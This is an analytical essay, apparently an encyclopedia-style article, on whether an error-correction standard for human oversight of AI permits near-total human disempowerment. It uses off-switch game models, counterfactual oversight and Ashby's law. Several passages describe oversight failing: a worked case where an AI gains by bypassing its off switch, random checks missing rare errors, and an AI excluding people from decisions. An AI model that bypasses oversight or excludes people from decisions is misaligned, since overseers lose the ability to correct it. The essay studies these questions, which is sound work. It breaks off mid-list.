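# The objection that an error-correction threshold permits near-total human disempowerment

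## The threshold and the objection

The error-correction threshold is one rule for how much power people should keep over artificial intelligence (AI). Under this rule, humans have enough power if and only if they can detect, stop and reverse AI's serious mistakes. AI systems already do work and make decisions that people used to handle, and a rule of this kind limits how much more people should hand over.

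The objection is that the threshold permits too much. If human power matters only because it lets people correct AI, then people may give up every other kind of power without losing anything important. They could stop governing, producing or judging anything and still have "enough" power, as long as someone could inspect the machines, halt them and undo what they had done. Some people take this consequence as proof that the threshold leaves out something important, while others accept the consequence and deny that it is a fault.

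The threshold has no recognised author. It mostly appears as part of a wider view about AI safety or democracy, whose holders want people to keep other powers too. Someone can therefore value error correction without accepting the threshold as the only requirement, and an argument against that requirement alone may not refute their view.

### Power and its value

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes two kinds of power. "Power over" is the ability to affect what another agent does or can do, though Bales, following the political scientist Robert Dahl, defines it more narrowly as getting someone to act as they otherwise would not. "Power to" is the ability to bring about what one aims at. Bales describes it as the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and focuses mostly on the capacity to build a flourishing life. For example,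 a hermit with a good farm has plenty of "power to" but almost no "power over" anyone.

Being under someone's power is not always a loss. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. It would be odd to call those players disempowered. Handing a task to a machine is similar. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, people who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost power in any important sense, and many will be glad of the help.

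Bales names three kinds of loss that do amount to disempowerment:

- Incapacitation is the loss of power to in daily life, such as the ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and make a meaningful life.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.
- Domination, for Bales, is being under another's illegitimate power. The term has a more exact sense in Philip Pettit's theory of freedom: a person is dominated when another has the power to interfere with their choices and they cannot control that power, whether or not the other ever uses it. "Domination" has Pettit's sense from here on.

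Bales mostly sets aside whether these losses are bad, but remarks that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a democracy losing it. The threshold dispute concerns this question of value. Something has instrumental value if it is worth having for what it brings about, as a fire extinguisher is, and intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake, as many people think friendship is. Many things have both. The candidate for intrinsic value in this dispute is agency, which means directing one's own life, or a community's common life, by one's own decisions. If agency has intrinsic value, a population that loses it has lost something even when every decision made on its behalf is good.

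### Why correction is an attractive standard

AI systems and the people who build them make mistakes. The AI company Anthropic lists on its *Alignment* page a report from 9 October 2026 on unintended actions that its Claude models took during evaluations and internal use. Because the same model works in a great many conversations at once, a single error can repeat or compound before anyone notices. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, comes close to stating the threshold when it calls for humans to keep "enough oversight and control" to limit such errors and change course, though it does so as part of a broader concern for pluralism and legitimate government. In *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic explains that it ranks oversight above ethics because current models can go wrong, not because it thinks safety matters more in the end.

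There is a more general argument for correction, which does not depend on any particular list of values. People disagree about how much liberty, equality, prosperity and tradition matter, and many are unsure of their own view. If a society can reverse its mistakes, it can recover any of these goods after losing it. If it cannot, a single misjudgement about any one of them may be permanent. The power to correct therefore protects whatever else turns out to be valuable, and people can agree to keep it without first agreeing on what it protects. (Formal work on the value of an off switch makes a related point with mathematics.)

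*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that notices an open refrigerator door and does not know whether its user meant to leave it open. If the assistant shuts the door and the user wanted the food warm, the user can still warm it later, but if it leaves the door open and the user had forgotten to close it, the food spoils and cannot be recovered. So the assistant shuts the door and tells the user. It can make this choice by judging which mistake the user could undo, without a theory of what the user ought to want.

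Potham and Harms use the idea AI researchers call corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let humans correct it, change it or shut it down. In an influential account, *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a system that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that the system stay correctable. Such a system turns off when the overseer presses the button because that is what the overseer wants. Its understanding of the overseer may be wrong in many details, but it needs little insight to predict that the overseer dislikes being lied to, wants the off switch to work, and would like that understanding to improve. A system that starts out roughly right therefore helps its overseer make it and its successors more nearly right. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction". Designers need to capture human values only closely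 enough for correction to work.

If that is right, correction is far more attainable than perfection, which is a large part of its appeal. Christiano concedes that the argument is informal, and that a system that learns to be corrigible may still fail in conditions unlike those of its training. His account also goes well beyond the threshold and would give people much more than a veto. He says a corrigible AI should help people correct mistakes, make better decisions, clarify their preferences, acquire resources and keep effective control of those resources.

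The threshold also has a precedent in political philosophy. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Karl Popper (1988) argued that theorists of the state from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. He wanted to replace this with the practical question of how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. On this view, the case for democracy is that voters can peacefully dismiss a government that has done badly, which no dictatorship allows. The case does not depend on majorities being wise. Popper thought that they often misjudge, and that in any case governments rule everywhere, not the people. The error-correction threshold is close to Popper's idea, applied to AI systems instead of governments.

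It differs slightly, because Popper thought that more than removal mattered. The article condemns even a benevolent dictator, who "would rob all others of their responsibility", and with it their human rights and duties. That objection applies even if the dictator makes no mistakes. Popper also thought that the power of dismissal needs a good deal of institutional support to work. Voters can judge a government only if it is clearly responsible for what it did, so he preferred two large parties to a string of coalitions in which nobody carries the blame. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* praises the criterion's economy but notes that it gives no help when the rulers whom voters remove are the ones who believe in democracy.

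### The argument in steps

The words "when, and only when" join two claims. The first is that being able to correct AI's serious mistakes is necessary for humans to have enough power. The second, the sufficiency claim, is that this ability is enough, so humans need not keep any power beyond what correction requires. The objection concerns only the sufficiency claim.

Philosophers of distributive justice have studied thresholds like this one. Timmer (2021) distinguishes three theses that such views can include. The positive thesis is that it is morally valuable for people to have enough. The negative thesis is that once they have enough, no further distributive criteria apply. The milder shift thesis is that once people have enough, the reasons for giving them more change but do not disappear. The sufficiency claim is a negative thesis about power.

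With that in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. Human power matters only as a means of correcting AI.
2. Correcting AI needs only a small part of the power that humans now have.
3. People may trade away what has no value for any gain, however small.
4. Therefore humans may give up almost all their power in return for any gain, provided that someone keeps the part that correction needs.

Suppose that human power stands at 100 on some scale, that correction requires 1, and that a proposed handover to AI would reduce people's power from 100 to 1 while raising their welfare from 50 to 50.001. On the sufficiency claim, the 99 lost units don't matter, so the tiny gain in welfare is reason enough for the handover. But if each unit of power above the threshold is worth a tenth of a unit of welfare, the handover would have to raise welfare by 9.9 units to be worthwhile, far more than the 0.001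 it offers. Power is not really a single quantity, but the example shows that the objection works only if surplus power counts for exactly nothing. Someone who holds the shift thesis, and thinks that power above the threshold counts for less but still counts, can refuse the trade.

Step 1 is also stronger than it may look, because it rules out more than intrinsic value. Someone could think that power is never worth having for its own sake and still reject step 1, because power has other uses. For example, people learn from running things, and they can bargain when others need their labour. The evidence on intrinsic value comes from thought experiments about lives that go well under someone else's direction, the debate over whether someone with a kind master is free, and experiments that measure how much people will pay to decide for themselves. The payment experiments show what people value,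 which doesn't prove that it is valuable, but a defender of step 1 still has to explain the results.

Formal models of overseers and machines can help test the claim in step 2 that correction needs little power. The claim also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake, because a panel that decides this has more influence than its title suggests. Evidence from real overseers and institutions is relevant too. If those who lose their other powers soon lose the power to correct as well, correction needs more power than it seems to.

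There are early grounds to doubt step 2. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three requirements for human intervention: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity. An organisation may keep the authority to shut down a system but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. Popper's voters can dismiss a government because an opposition is waiting to replace it. People who depend on an AI for food and have nothing to replace it would not dare to halt it, even if they could.

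Step 3 is close to a truism if "no value" means no value of any kind, so most of the dispute is about the other two steps. Step 3 is most open to challenge on grounds of uncertainty, because someone who is only fairly confident that surplus power is worthless should hesitate to give it up for a small gain, especially if they could not get it back.

The conclusion is only that the threshold permits disempowering humanity, not that it recommends doing so. A defender can add that disempowering humanity would often be foolish. A recommendation would need a further premise, such as that people ought to take any trade that leaves them better off overall. Still, the permission matters when other forces push the same way. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman describes strong economic incentives to let AI run companies, and perhaps armies and governments, even if researchers succeed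 in making AI do what people intend. Someone who wanted to resist those incentives could not appeal to the threshold as long as the means of correction stayed in place.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* makes a related prediction. It argues that if developers place humans "in-the-loop" to judge harm and do nothing else to protect agency, the resulting systems will wear agency away, in ways that people become less and less able to detect. This causal claim could be false even if the objection is sound, because a threshold can permit disempowerment that never happens.

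None of this counts against correction as a necessary condition. Anyone persuaded by the objection will conclude that people should have other powers in addition to the power to correct AI. A counterexample to the necessary condition would be a world where people could not undo AI's serious mistakes but still had all the power they ought to have, and the objection contains no such case.

### The veto example

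In an imagined case that illustrates the objection, AI runs production, administration, law and culture well, and people are healthy, safe and comfortable. An elected panel of 100 people can inspect, halt and reverse anything the AI does. The panel makes no other decisions, and no other human body makes any. Individuals still make private choices, but within arrangements that no human designed.

In the AI Podcast's *How to Build AGI?*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a similar arrangement as an ideal world. Humanity would be like the board of a company, with an artificial general intelligence as its chief executive. The people of each city or country would vote on what the AI that represents them should do, and they could always press the reset button. These voters have more power than the panel in the veto example, which has the reset button but cannot give instructions.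 *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats the power to define an AI system's goals and the final authority to reject or alter its output as separate parts of human agency, and holds that people need both.

It is easy to imagine something like the panel arising gradually. *The last era of human mistakes* observes that anyone facing a high-stakes decision about a chess position would now consult a computer, and would keep some good players mainly to catch possible computer errors. Airliners still have pilots, although the autopilot is often safer. If AI became that reliable in government and commerce, then by the same reasoning people there would be kept mainly to catch its errors.

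Of Bales's three kinds of disempowerment, the example involves very little incapacitation, at least if a comfortable life with no public role can be a flourishing one. Disenfranchisement is nearly complete, because the panel can only block a direction for civilisation, not choose one. It is harder to say whether the AI dominates people, because the panel controls the AI's power to interfere, while everyone else controls it only by voting for the panel. A panel that can halt everything could also use that threat to get its way on other matters, as presidents do with a veto. The example rules this out by allowing the panel to act only against mistakes, but that restriction is weak if "mistake" is loosely defined.

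In this world, humans have power over fewer matters (scope), and fewer people have any power (distribution). The two can vary independently. If every adult could vote on each decision to halt or reverse the AI, distribution would be as wide as possible, but scope would stay as narrow as before. If the 100 also directed the economy, wrote the laws and commissioned the art, scope would be wide, but nearly everyone would still have no power. One unelected engineer who is just as good at spotting errors could also replace the panel. All of these arrangements satisfy the threshold equally well if correction works equally well in each. "Near-total disempowerment" can therefore mean either that humans lose almost all kinds of power or that only a few people keep any. *Human empowerment in an AI society* draws a similar contrast between power concentrating among a few actors, as under an authoritarian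 regime, and every participant losing influence at once, as in an arms race that no country wanted.

Proposals for correctable AI also often leave open how the power to correct it should be distributed. Potham and Harms want AI systems whose single goal is to empower a "designated" human principal to guide, correct and control them. They suggest certifying principals for competence and ethical grounding, but leave democratic control by many principals to future research. In the discussion beneath Christiano's essay, one reader asks who could correct an AI that enforces a treaty. If either party could, the treaty would bind nobody. A judiciary might do it, but then someone has to decide how to set it up.

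Some even advocate narrow distribution. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that if many people held very powerful AI, only total surveillance could prevent one of them from causing a catastrophe, and that surveillance would itself concentrate power. A defender of the threshold who dislikes this conclusion can answer that a lone engineer might neglect or abuse the switch, and that many people catch more errors than one. That is a good reason to prefer the panel to the engineer, but it justifies wide participation only as far as participation improves correction. If 100 people could catch as many errors as eight billion, there would be no reason on this account to include anyone else.

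## How much power correction needs: formal models

Step 2 of the objection holds that correcting AI takes only a small part of the power humans now have. Several models simple enough to check by hand bear on this claim. The best known supports step 2 so strongly that it is also a problem for the error-correction threshold, because in that model even the power to correct AI loses its value as AI improves. An older result from control theory counts against step 2, at least where nobody can safely stop the machine.

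### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering a single action. The action is worth u to a human, and u may be negative. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know u for certain. It can act at once for a payoff of u, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, which yields u, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

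A perfectly rational human who knows u will allow every good action and stop every bad one. Waiting therefore has an expected value of E[max(u, 0)], while acting at once has an expected value of E[u]. Waiting can never do worse, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch. If the action might turn out either good or bad, waiting does strictly better, because the human's decision reveals which it is.

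Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to know when a machine would leave its off switch alone. But the robot and the human share the same payoff in this game, so the difference between waiting and acting also measures what the human gains from having a switch. Suppose that an action is normally worth +10 but that, with probability p, it is a mistake worth −40. Acting at once yields 10(1 − p) − 40p on average. Deferring to a perfect judge yields 10(1 − p), so the switch is worth 40p. (This holds while p is below 0.2. Above that, the robot would do better to switch itself off than to act unsupervised.)

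| Chance of a mistake (p) | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Gain from a perfect judge | Gain if the judge wrongly stops 5% of good actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3.55 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 | −0.095 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.04 | −0.46 |

The switch loses nine-tenths of its value each time the AI becomes ten times more reliable. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave u a bell-shaped distribution, they similarly found that the gain from waiting shrank towards zero as the robot's uncertainty did.

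Real judges make mistakes too. If the judge wrongly stops 5% of good actions, deferring becomes a net loss once p falls below about 0.012, or one harmful action in 81. At p = 0.001, 100,000 actions include 100 harmful ones. The judge stops all of those, which saves 4,000, but also stops 4,995 good ones, which loses 49,950. About 98% of the judge's stops are false alarms.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because its task is clear and the child can't judge its driving well. Their formula for an imperfect human is rather generous, since it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. By that formula, someone who wrongly stops 5% of the +10 actions would let a −40 action through about once in 130,000 times. In practice, the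 worst errors may be the hardest to recognise. If the person misses half of the harmful actions, the break-even point doubles to about p = 0.024.

Later versions of the game keep this balance. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an AI facing a fallible human leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants. But designers cannot simply add more uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too unsure will keep asking and be too inefficient to be useful.

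On this model, the case for all human power, including the power to correct, weakens as AI improves. This is a problem for defenders of the threshold, who want people to keep the power to correct. If power is valuable only for what it adds to the results, then with a good enough AI, the panel in the veto example would make the results worse.

A defender can respond by improving the judge. Suppose a second reviewer must agree before anyone stops an action, both reviewers catch every harmful action, and their false alarms are independent. They then wrongly stop only 0.25% of good actions, and the break-even point falls to about one mistake in 1,600. So as AI gets better, its overseers must also get better to be worth having. This might mean a panel of 200 instead of 100, which is still a tiny share of humanity.

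The overseers also need to know something the AI does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that has obtained code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is old or new. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, new code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0, and all four combinations are equally likely. If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of +1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to +7/4. So even with a perfectly rational human and a perfectly helpful AI, it can be best for the AI to bypass the off switch.

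Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. In the veto example, the panel's judgement would add nothing unless its members knew something the AI did not, perhaps about what people want or how a policy feels to those who live under it. People learn much of this by running things and living with the results, so taking those activities away could make them worse at correcting errors.

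### Rare disasters, uncertainty and shared errors

Whether the switch loses value as mistakes become rarer depends partly on how much harm each mistake does. The switch is worth the probability of a mistake times the harm it prevents, so its value falls unless the harm grows enough to offset the lower probability. If a mistake does 40,000 units of harm instead of 40, even the judge who wrongly stops 5% of good actions is worth keeping until mistakes are rarer than about one in 80,000. An AI that runs more of the world can do more damage when it fails, so the probability of a mistake could fall a thousandfold without making the switch less valuable.

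The calculation also assumes that everyone knows p. Suppose the overseers think there is an 80% chance that p is 0.001 and a 20% chance that it is 0.1. The expected value of p is then 0.0208, and the fallible judge yields a gain of 0.34 per action instead of a loss of 0.46. This is a good reason to supervise a new system closely, but a weaker reason to supervise it forever, because a short trial would usually show which value is right, provided mistakes were easy to recognise and p did not change afterwards. If p were 0.1, there would be a 99% chance of at least one mistake in the first 44 actions.

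The game also simplifies by treating actions one at a time, although copies of the same model can fail together. If a million copies each make one decision a day with p = 0.001, and their failures are independent, they will make about 1,000 mistakes every day. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they will make no mistakes on about 999 days out of 1,000 and a million on the other. The average is the same, so the game puts the same value on the switch in both cases. But a health service can cope with 1,000 wrong prescriptions every day far more easily than with a million in a single day.

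Shared errors also weaken the obvious substitute for human judges, AI systems that check one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten honest copies of one language model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their joint accuracy was 67.6%, slightly below the 70.2% of a single copy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of that correlation would appear among any competent forecasters, human or machine, because an unlikely event makes them all wrong in the same direction. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance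 would predict, which surprising events cannot explain so easily.

Correlated failures can make a backup system much less useful. If two systems each fail once in 100 cases and their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 cases. With a correlation of 0.7, both will fail about once in 142. A human whose mistakes differ from the machine's is therefore more valuable as a check than you would expect from the human's accuracy alone.

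### A human in the counterfactual loop

Even if some human judgement is essential, humans may not need to exercise it often. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, describes a system that consults people very rarely. Each time the system needs guidance, it flips a coin that lands heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. If the coin lands heads, the system asks a human, who may take hours or days to reply. Either way, the system predicts what the human would say if asked, and acts on the prediction.

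With a coin like that, a system that made ten million decisions a day would consult people about 100 of them, or one for each member of the panel in the veto example. Christiano gives two reasons why the rate should not fall to zero. Overseers who step in once a century may have forgotten what they are supposed to do, and the AI needs some real answers to learn from. Neither reason requires much involvement, and Christiano thinks that one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions each day or month. (How quickly real overseers lose their skills is a question for evidence from workplaces.)

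This arrangement gives people more influence than a veto does, because their predicted judgements shape every decision. Those judgements could even be democratic, since Christiano suggests that replies can take long enough for a whole electorate to act as the human. If the scheme worked, it would strongly support step 2, because people could correct an AI without making any of its routine decisions.

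This scheme can fail if the system predicts people badly, and random checks are poor at revealing rare failures. Suppose the system misjudges what the human would say in one decision per million. At ten million decisions a day, it makes ten such errors daily. If random checks cover one decision in 100,000, they will catch one of these errors only about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years, and by then the system will have made around 100,000 of them. An error that affected one decision in 100 would turn up in about a day.

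Overseers could find more of the rare errors by choosing unusual or high-stakes decisions to review instead of relying on the coin. They could also listen to complaints, since the people harmed by a mistake are often the first to notice it. But those people would need enough information to recognise the mistake and a way to get the panel's attention, and the veto example gives them neither. Christiano points out that all oversight depends on the system's cooperation. A flexible system aiming to exclude people from decision-making would have many chances to do so.

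### Measuring what people would lose

In the counterfactual loop, human judgement could guide everything while humans decided almost nothing. Saying how much power they would have lost takes a measure of power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose one based on how many goals a person could reach. They want AI systems to pursue a version that combines everyone's power, but the formula for one person can stand alone:

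I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ)

Each C is a number from 0 to 1 for one possible goal, roughly the probability that the person would reach that goal if they tried, discounted for delay. It allows for the person's own mistakes and what other people are likely to do. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. The logarithm puts the answer in bits.

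A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. Twenty independent choices of this kind give 20 bits, because they allow 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Uncertainty reduces power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses between two coin tosses. The person can reach each of the four possible results with probability one half, so with ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and the person has log₂(1) = 0 bits.

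Suppose a community faces 20 public questions with eight possible answers each, and can bring about any answer it chooses. It has 3 bits of choice per question, or 60 in all. If an AI instead proposes one answer to each question and a panel can only accept or refuse it, 20 bits remain, and they belong to the panel rather than the community. If the panel may refuse only genuine mistakes, and the AI makes just one, only 1 bit remains.

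Applied to individuals, the measure can give strange results. In a close election, either result has about a 50% chance whatever a particular voter does, so that voter's power is log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = −1 bit. If an AI abolishes elections and always governs in the same way, the outcome is certain and the score rises to 0, so by this measure the voter gains power by losing the vote. This happens because the formula lowers the score when outcomes are unpredictable. Heitzig and Potham chose ζ = 2 partly so that pure chance among several outcomes would score as far below zero as a free choice among them scores above it. They mention that the power of groups could be measured instead. As a group, the voters fall from 1 bit to 0, which is much closer to what most people would mean by disempowerment.

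The score also depends on how finely one divides the possible goals, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge. Someone who can paint a house in any of 1,000 colours has about 10 bits of power, while a nation that can choose between war and peace has only one. A comfortable world run by AI, with endless choice of goods and entertainment, might therefore score higher than the present one even if nobody had a say in public affairs. The measure is useful for describing how many options people would lose, but it cannot settle the sufficiency claim, which is that the lost options do not matter.

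### The law of requisite variety

Bits also provide a way to estimate how much power correction needs. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), modeled control as a game. A disturbance affects a system, a regulator picks a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Suppose there are nine disturbances and three responses, and no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Even the regulator's best strategy will then produce at least three different outcomes across the nine disturbances. To get the same good outcome every time, the regulator needs nine responses.

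Ashby's law of requisite variety is the general result that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that need different responses. Measured in bits, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. The law follows from counting, so no invention can get around it.

With an off switch, people can only let the AI carry on or stop it. That is enough only where stopping is a safe response to every error. Letting go of the handle deals with nearly anything that can go wrong with a lawnmower, but switching everything off is the right response to almost no fault on a plane in flight.

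One reply from those who think correction needs little power is that people can use a switch more than once. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one of a million possible repairs if each answer rules out half of those that remain. Ashby calculated that, at one answer a second, this method could find a particular atom in the visible universe in just over four minutes. But somebody has to list the possible repairs, make sure the list contains the right one, and explain the options well enough for people to choose. If the faulty AI does this work, its mistake may affect the list too.

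The other reply is that people can build a machine to do the correcting. Ashby thought that a regulator could create another with greater capacity than its own, just as a crane driver can lift a load no human could lift unaided. People would then need only enough power to choose and check the corrector. This is a serious argument for step 2, but it works only if the corrector does not share the faults of the system it corrects.

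Ashby also showed that a regulator cannot be perfect if it detects disturbances only through their effects, because preventing every error would cut off the information it needs to prevent them. In practice, it uses small errors as warnings to prevent large ones. A panel that steps in only after something has gone wrong is a regulator of this kind. It works only if serious failures begin as small, visible ones, and a failure that affects every copy of a model at once may not begin that way.

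### An AI that runs hospitals

To see how much these details matter, suppose that an AI runs every hospital, from ordering supplies to performing operations, and that the panel can halt it at any time.

| What the AI gets wrong | What happens if the panel halts it | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| A pump gives a patient too much morphine | The overdose stops | Halting the pump |
| A ventilator pushes in too much air | The patient may stop breathing | A lower setting |
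| The wrong patients get intensive-care beds | Nobody new gets a bed | A better order of priority |
| The pharmacy orders too little insulin | It orders none | A larger order, placed in time |
| A surgical robot makes a bad cut | The operation stops halfway | A surgeon who can finish it |

These five errors need five different responses, and halting is the right one only for the first. (People may also disagree about which patients are the wrong ones to get beds, and extra responses would not settle that.)

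This problem doesn't appear in the off-switch game because the game sets the value of stopping at 0. Suppose halting the hospital AI has a value of −30. Stopping a −40 mistake then saves only 10, so a perfect judge is worth 10p instead of 40p. If halting has a value of −40 or lower, a perfect judge has no reason to press the switch and is worth nothing, however often the AI goes wrong.

People can make halting the AI less harmful by keeping an alternative ready. This requires nurses who can keep a patient breathing by hand, surgeons who still operate, stocks of medicine, and managers who know how to run a ward. All of these involve "power to", in Bales's sense, and the panel in the veto example has none of them. A second AI could do some of the work, but it would probably have learned from much the same medical literature as the first.

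A defender of the threshold can fairly say that it already requires all this. If people cannot safely stop a mistake or put it right, they lack the power to reverse it and so fall below the threshold. On that reading, the 100 people with a switch in the veto example also fall below it, because they could not really correct an AI that ran everything. But correction then takes much more power than the objection assumed. If emergency care needed a tenth of today's hospital staff, people would have to keep that many staff practising, along with similar reserves for electricity, water and food.

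Even so, humans could lose a great deal of power and still be able to correct AI, and the reserves would protect human roles very unevenly. Stopping an AI is often safe in lawmaking and culture, because the old law usually stays in force when the panel blocks a new one, and a month without AI-made films endangers no one. Correction in those areas may therefore require little more than an off switch. The need for correction is a good reason to keep training nurses and engineers, but a much weaker reason to keep human legislators or artists.

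## Who decides what counts as a mistake

Correcting technical failures gives people little reason to keep human legislators, but they might think that losing those legislators is itself a serious mistake. If the error-correction threshold lets people count their own loss of power as a mistake, it already requires that they be able to reverse that loss, and the objection seems to fail.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* supports a reply of this kind. It holds that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action, provided they can shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. On this view, people can hand over a task without being disempowered as long as they can take it back.

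Whether the reply works depends on what "mistake" means. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Objective reading:** a mistake is a departure from the AI's stated objective.
- **Wants reading:** a mistake is a departure from what people now want.
- **Reflection reading:** a mistake is anything people would reject on informed reflection, including their own disempowerment.

### The objection on each reading

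The objection succeeds on the objective reading. If the AI's objective for towns is short journeys and cheap housing, and it achieves both, it has made no mistake, even if no human has had a say in any town for fifty years. Few defenders would want this reading, though, because it also prevents people from correcting a bad objective. If the objective leaves out playgrounds by oversight and the AI builds over all of them, the panel has no mistake to correct. Someone could add human agency to the objective, but that requires authority over objectives, which the panel in the veto example lacks.

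On the wants reading, the objection succeeds in part. If people want to run their towns again and the AI will not let them, the AI is making a mistake, and people must be able to end it. But this requirement does not protect people who are content to let the AI carry on from disempowerment, and it may not protect a minority who are not content. People may also want each step of a handover without wanting the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how individually reasonable delegations can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. A town might gladly give up running its buses, then its parks, then its building permits, without ever voting on whether its council should give up all its powers.

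It is also hard to say what people "now want". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes short-term wants from practical goals, lasting commitments and general values, all of which can conflict. It also cites evidence that people's answers depend on how a question is worded. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same. Citizens might likewise give one answer when asked about keeping a planner that saves lives and another when asked about having a say in their own street.

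On the reflection reading, disempowerment is a mistake if people would reject it after learning the facts and thinking them over. The objection then succeeds only if people would still accept their position after doing so. Taken literally, this test protects even contented people who would object if they thought harder. But somebody has to work out what they would think. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI can serve an idealised version of people's wants only if someone first makes a value judgement about which version is right. If the AI made that judgement, it would be deciding whether humans would object to its own rule.

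### A vote to take back town planning

Suppose that in the veto example, 60% of citizens vote for panel members who promise to take town planning back from the AI. The AI correctly forecasts that, in a town of 200,000 people, human planners would add ten minutes to the average journey and cause two more road deaths a year. The panel may act only against mistakes, so it must decide whether the mistake is leaving planning to the AI or taking it back.

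On the objective reading, the vote is an error, because the AI was planning the towns well. On the wants reading, it depends on why people voted as they did. Some may have wrongly expected humans to build better towns, while others may want to plan their own towns even if the results are as bad as forecast, which involves no factual error. Publishing the forecast and voting again is one way to tell. If support falls from 60% to 35%, the first vote rested largely on a false belief. If support settles at 55% after a long and well-informed debate, the vote is a correction on the reflection reading, even though the towns will get worse.

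It does not follow that the majority ought to get its way. The two people who die may have voted to keep the AI, or been too young to vote. Someone who thinks that agency matters in itself can still think that 55% of a town may not buy it with other people's lives. (Elected governments do make choices of this kind, such as when they set speed limits.)

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) describes a catch-22 for people under a benevolent and far more intelligent AI, who can either assert their agency and get worse results or submit. Krook compares submission to a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot act in their own interests. The comparison supports the voters' case, because a court should appoint a guardian when a person cannot manage, not merely when somebody else would manage better, and citizens who knowingly accept a longer journey are not incapable.

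People might avoid most of the downside by drawing up the plans themselves with the AI's advice. But if the advice is nearly always better than their own ideas, they may stop questioning it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk starts to act, in effect, through its user as the user stops second-guessing it. A check at launch that no single answer can do much harm will miss this, because the system's influence grows afterwards.

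### The defender's dilemma

The town-planning vote creates a dilemma for the threshold's defender. If "mistake" is defined narrowly enough for an auditor to check against a stated objective, the threshold permits the AI to keep governing people who want to govern themselves. If it is defined broadly enough to make the vote a correction, people need authority over ends as well as the power to fix faults. They must be able to learn what the AI decided and why, propose alternatives, settle their disagreements and put the result into effect. An off switch gives them none of these abilities, so the threshold is no longer a minimal standard. Step 2 of the objection, which says that correction needs only a little power, also becomes much harder to defend.

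Letting someone else decide what counts as a mistake doesn't help. If the AI decides, it can dismiss any challenge to its authority as an error. If the panel does, 100 people choose which of everyone else's wishes deserve respect. If the citizens do, they can call anything a mistake and overturn it, so the restriction to mistakes no longer limits them.

A defender could accept the wide reading and reply that it still requires less than active self-government. Shareholders who can dismiss a board do not have to run the company, and citizens could likewise hold the authority to take back town planning but leave it unused for centuries. Some political philosophers think that the ability to contest decisions is most of what freedom requires. This position is reasonable, but it is very different from the panel with a switch. It also leaves a smaller objection, that the threshold permits a world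 where people could govern themselves but never do. Whether they would be missing anything depends on whether there is value in exercising agency or only in being able to.

### If agency might matter

There is also an argument for the wide reading that does not assume that agency has intrinsic value:

1. People do not know whether agency has intrinsic value.
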